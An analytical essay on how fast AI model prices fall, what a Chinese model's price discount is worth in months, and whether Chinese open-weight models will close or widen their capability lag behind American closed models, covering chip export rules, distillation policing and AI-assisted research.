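The price of a given level of capability falls several-fold a year, whoever sells it. A cheap Chinese model therefore gives buyers an earlier price cut that they would probably have got anyway. It is harder to tell whether Chinese models will stay cheaper than Western ones and continue to lag behind them.

### How fast prices fall

For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' website saved between April 2024 and November 2025. To get the price of running a whole benchmark, they multiplied the cheapest seller's prices for each model by the number of tokens, including reasoning tokens, that the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

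They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × (adjusted score) + c × (time)

The value of c gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. The adjusted score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. The main results cover only models that were on the efficient frontier when they appeared.

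| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Plausible range | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | – |

The range for coding includes a price rise, so that estimate is weak. Prices also fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

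Competition among hosts leaves little room for a markup on open-weight models, so their prices roughly follow costs. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. After adjusting for that improvement, open-weight prices still fall threefold a year, which the researchers attribute to better methods.

Older estimates of the price decline were higher. According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, an essay on the economics of AI, Epoch AI's 2025 study found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, with a median of 50. Gundlach and colleagues think their rates are lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, start after the rapid early period and include far more models. An example in the essay also fits the lower rates. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate science questions fell from $30 per million input tokens in early 2023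 to less than $0.10 three years later, a 300-fold drop, or about 6.7-fold a year.

Neither study covers most of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots current trends in output price and cost per task for models above fixed levels of its Progress Index.

This year's prices suggest that costs fall in steps. In the last two weeks of July, the cost per task of scoring about 50 on the Intelligence Index fell from $0.21 to about $0.03 when DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, but DeepSeek raised its prices within weeks. Moonshot's output price fell by a third in the 99 days between Kimi K3 and the stronger K3.1 Pro, equivalent to about a 4.5-fold fall over a year.

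Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took much more computing. A buyer whose tasks stay the same pays less every year, but one who always moves to the newest flagship may pay more.

### What a discount is worth in months

If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a discount d on an equally good model is worth

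months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − d)) ÷ ln(r).

| Discount | Prices fall 1.7-fold a year | 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 months | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 80% | 36 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 52 months | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price is half that of Claude Opus 5.5. If the two models do the buyer's job equally well, that discount equals four or five months of price decline at the middle rates. Kimi K3.1 Pro is no cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same list price.

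The saving is usually smaller when measured by cost per task than by list price. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the same level on the Progress Index 52 days later at a list price 80% lower, a saving worth 8 to 12 months. But K3.1 Pro cost $3.68 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $10.85, a saving of 66%, which is worth 6 to 8 months.

Comparisons with older models exaggerate the discount. The rebar essay compares Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, at $0.10 for input, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00, and calls the difference a 97% discount for comparable performance. But Sonnet 4.5 was about five months older. If prices fall 10-fold a year, those five months account for a factor of 2.6 in the 30-fold price difference. The claim of comparable performance also relies on selected results from Alibaba.

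Waiting for lower prices saves money only if the buyer then switches models, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found just one such cut among the closed models in their data, so OpenAI's July cuts to Luna and Terra were unusual. If Chinese and American prices fall at the same rate, the buyer of the cheaper model stays the same number of months ahead on price. If the price difference is shrinking, a company that needs half a year to approve and install a Chinese model could lose most of the benefit.

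### Will the price difference shrink?

In the second half of 2026, Chinese price rises, American cuts and cheap small models such as GPT-6 Luna all narrowed the price difference. The rebar essay compares low-cost AI models to the small steel mills of the 1960s. Those mills, which cost a fraction as much to build, took over the market for rebar, the cheapest steel product, and then moved up to better ones. The essay argues that AI models will go the same way, because most sellers accept requests in the same format and a customer can switch by changing two lines of code. American prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models, which differs much less between the two countries than prices do. Anthropic's reported 85% margin suggests that its prices hadn't fallen that far by October.

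US chip rules may narrow the price difference by making computing more expensive for Chinese developers. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) describes the rule as a threat to their ability to develop competitive models cheaply. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rent for an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. The rule could therefore also make computing cheaper for Chinese developers' rivals.

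The price difference remains large for new flagship models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 launched at five times the price of K3.1 Pro, and Fable 5.2 still costs four times as much. American companies can charge extra for the best models as long as only they sell them, so the price difference will probably last longer for those models than for mid-range ones.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

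In mid-2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and Dborin (2026) noted in *Prediction* that a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, however, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Dborin hadn't taken the line seriously. Repeating the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks showed Chinese models lagging by just under five months on average, with almost no trend over time. The lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

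A straight line assumes a good deal about both groups' speed of progress. The lag changes according to

change in lag per month = 1 − (follower's speed ÷ leader's speed),

where the leader's speed is the rate at which it passed through the levels the follower is reaching now. For the lag to shrink by one month every six, the follower has to keep improving about 17% faster than the leader did. A straight line also doesn't stop at zero, so it would have put open models in the lead from 4 December.

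Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. A follower that stays 8 points behind is 16 months behind at the slower rate but only 7 months behind at the faster one. Part of the decline that Dborin plotted may therefore be a one-time effect of the leaders' faster progress, which would not continue as a straight-line trend implies.

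The oldest points on such a plot are the least reliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the Intelligence Index uses today's hard tests, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is noisy. The Progress Index shows little sign of a steady decline in the lag. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, about the same as K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

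### Why the gap might close

The best argument that the capability gap will close comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use each era's own benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era because rivals always work out how a new kind of model was made.

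The trend covers only three eras, and leading American developers released closed models much more often in the third. They released one every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Counted in those releases, open models took about 2.2 to catch up in the reasoning era and 2.9 to 3.6 in the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

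Chinese developers may also find ways around a shortage of chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Confirmation by independent tests would be good evidence that Chinese developers can keep improving their models without much more computing power.

### Why the gap might widen

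**Computing power.** The November rule requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users. AP's *New rules to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) calls it the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which summarises reporting by the news site The Information. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing from abroad and has already dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia.

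People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that its usual six months between major models could become a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing. Longer intervals would raise the average lag. If the lag is two to three months when a model comes out, it averages five to six months with a release every six months and eight to nine months with one a year. This assumes no other Chinese developer releases a better model in between.

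OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the capability gap could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if these measures blocked distillation completely. The headline of Ahmed's 2026 article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the nine-month figure without that condition.

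In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that changes in distillation won't decide the balance. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think these changes may have a significant influence. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what those developers gain from American chips and models, and ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. The delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, offers some early evidence. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has about three trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

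Lambert expects American closed models to draw ahead for economic reasons. In mid-2026, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money as soon as later that year, and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months afterwards. Closed developers also have more people using their agents for real work, and they can train on that use. So far, the reported delays come from chips and distillation, not a lack of money.

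**AI-assisted research.** Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) that the strongest models now help to build their successors, so developers with better models could also improve them faster. Qi cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because Anthropic uses AI in its research. If a follower kept improving at the old speed, its lag would grow by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.47 months every month, or almost six months a year.

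The evidence for this is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of only 64 days in November 2026, a year after the speed-up began, so Chinese developers must have sped up too. But the scores Qi gives from version 5.0.2 of the Intelligence Index put K3.1 Pro 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 (47 against 65), a wider gap than the 11 or 12 points in other reports. Qi accepts that nobody has yet shown a lasting difference in speed. In September, JS Denain of Epoch AI likewise didn't consider the American companies' published data strong evidence that AI research was about to accelerate by itself, in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain was most struck by OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent, which was doubling every month.

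### Will the weights stay open?

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the gap between open and closed models would widen even if the gap between Chinese and American models didn't. Buyers would also lose the independent hosts that undercut the developers' prices. Lambert thinks who publishes weights will depend on economics. More developers now ask large hosts for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does with K3 and Amazon does with Ergo. Lambert said on a December podcast that whether this earns them enough money is a crucial question. Nobody outside the companies knows yet.

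Several things that could happen in 2027 would help to settle these arguments.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 by March, within about three months of the best American model | Limits on chips and distillation matter less than expected |
| Moonshot takes a year to release its next major model | Export controls widen the gap |
| The lag at release grows by several months over the year, although Chinese developers have enough chips | AI-assisted research widens the gap |
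| Chinese developers fail to raise money, and their models weaken three to nine months later | Lambert's economic argument |
| Open models match the first model of a new era in two to three months | SemiAnalysis' halving trend |
| Moonshot or Alibaba keeps its next flagship closed | Publishing weights doesn't pay |
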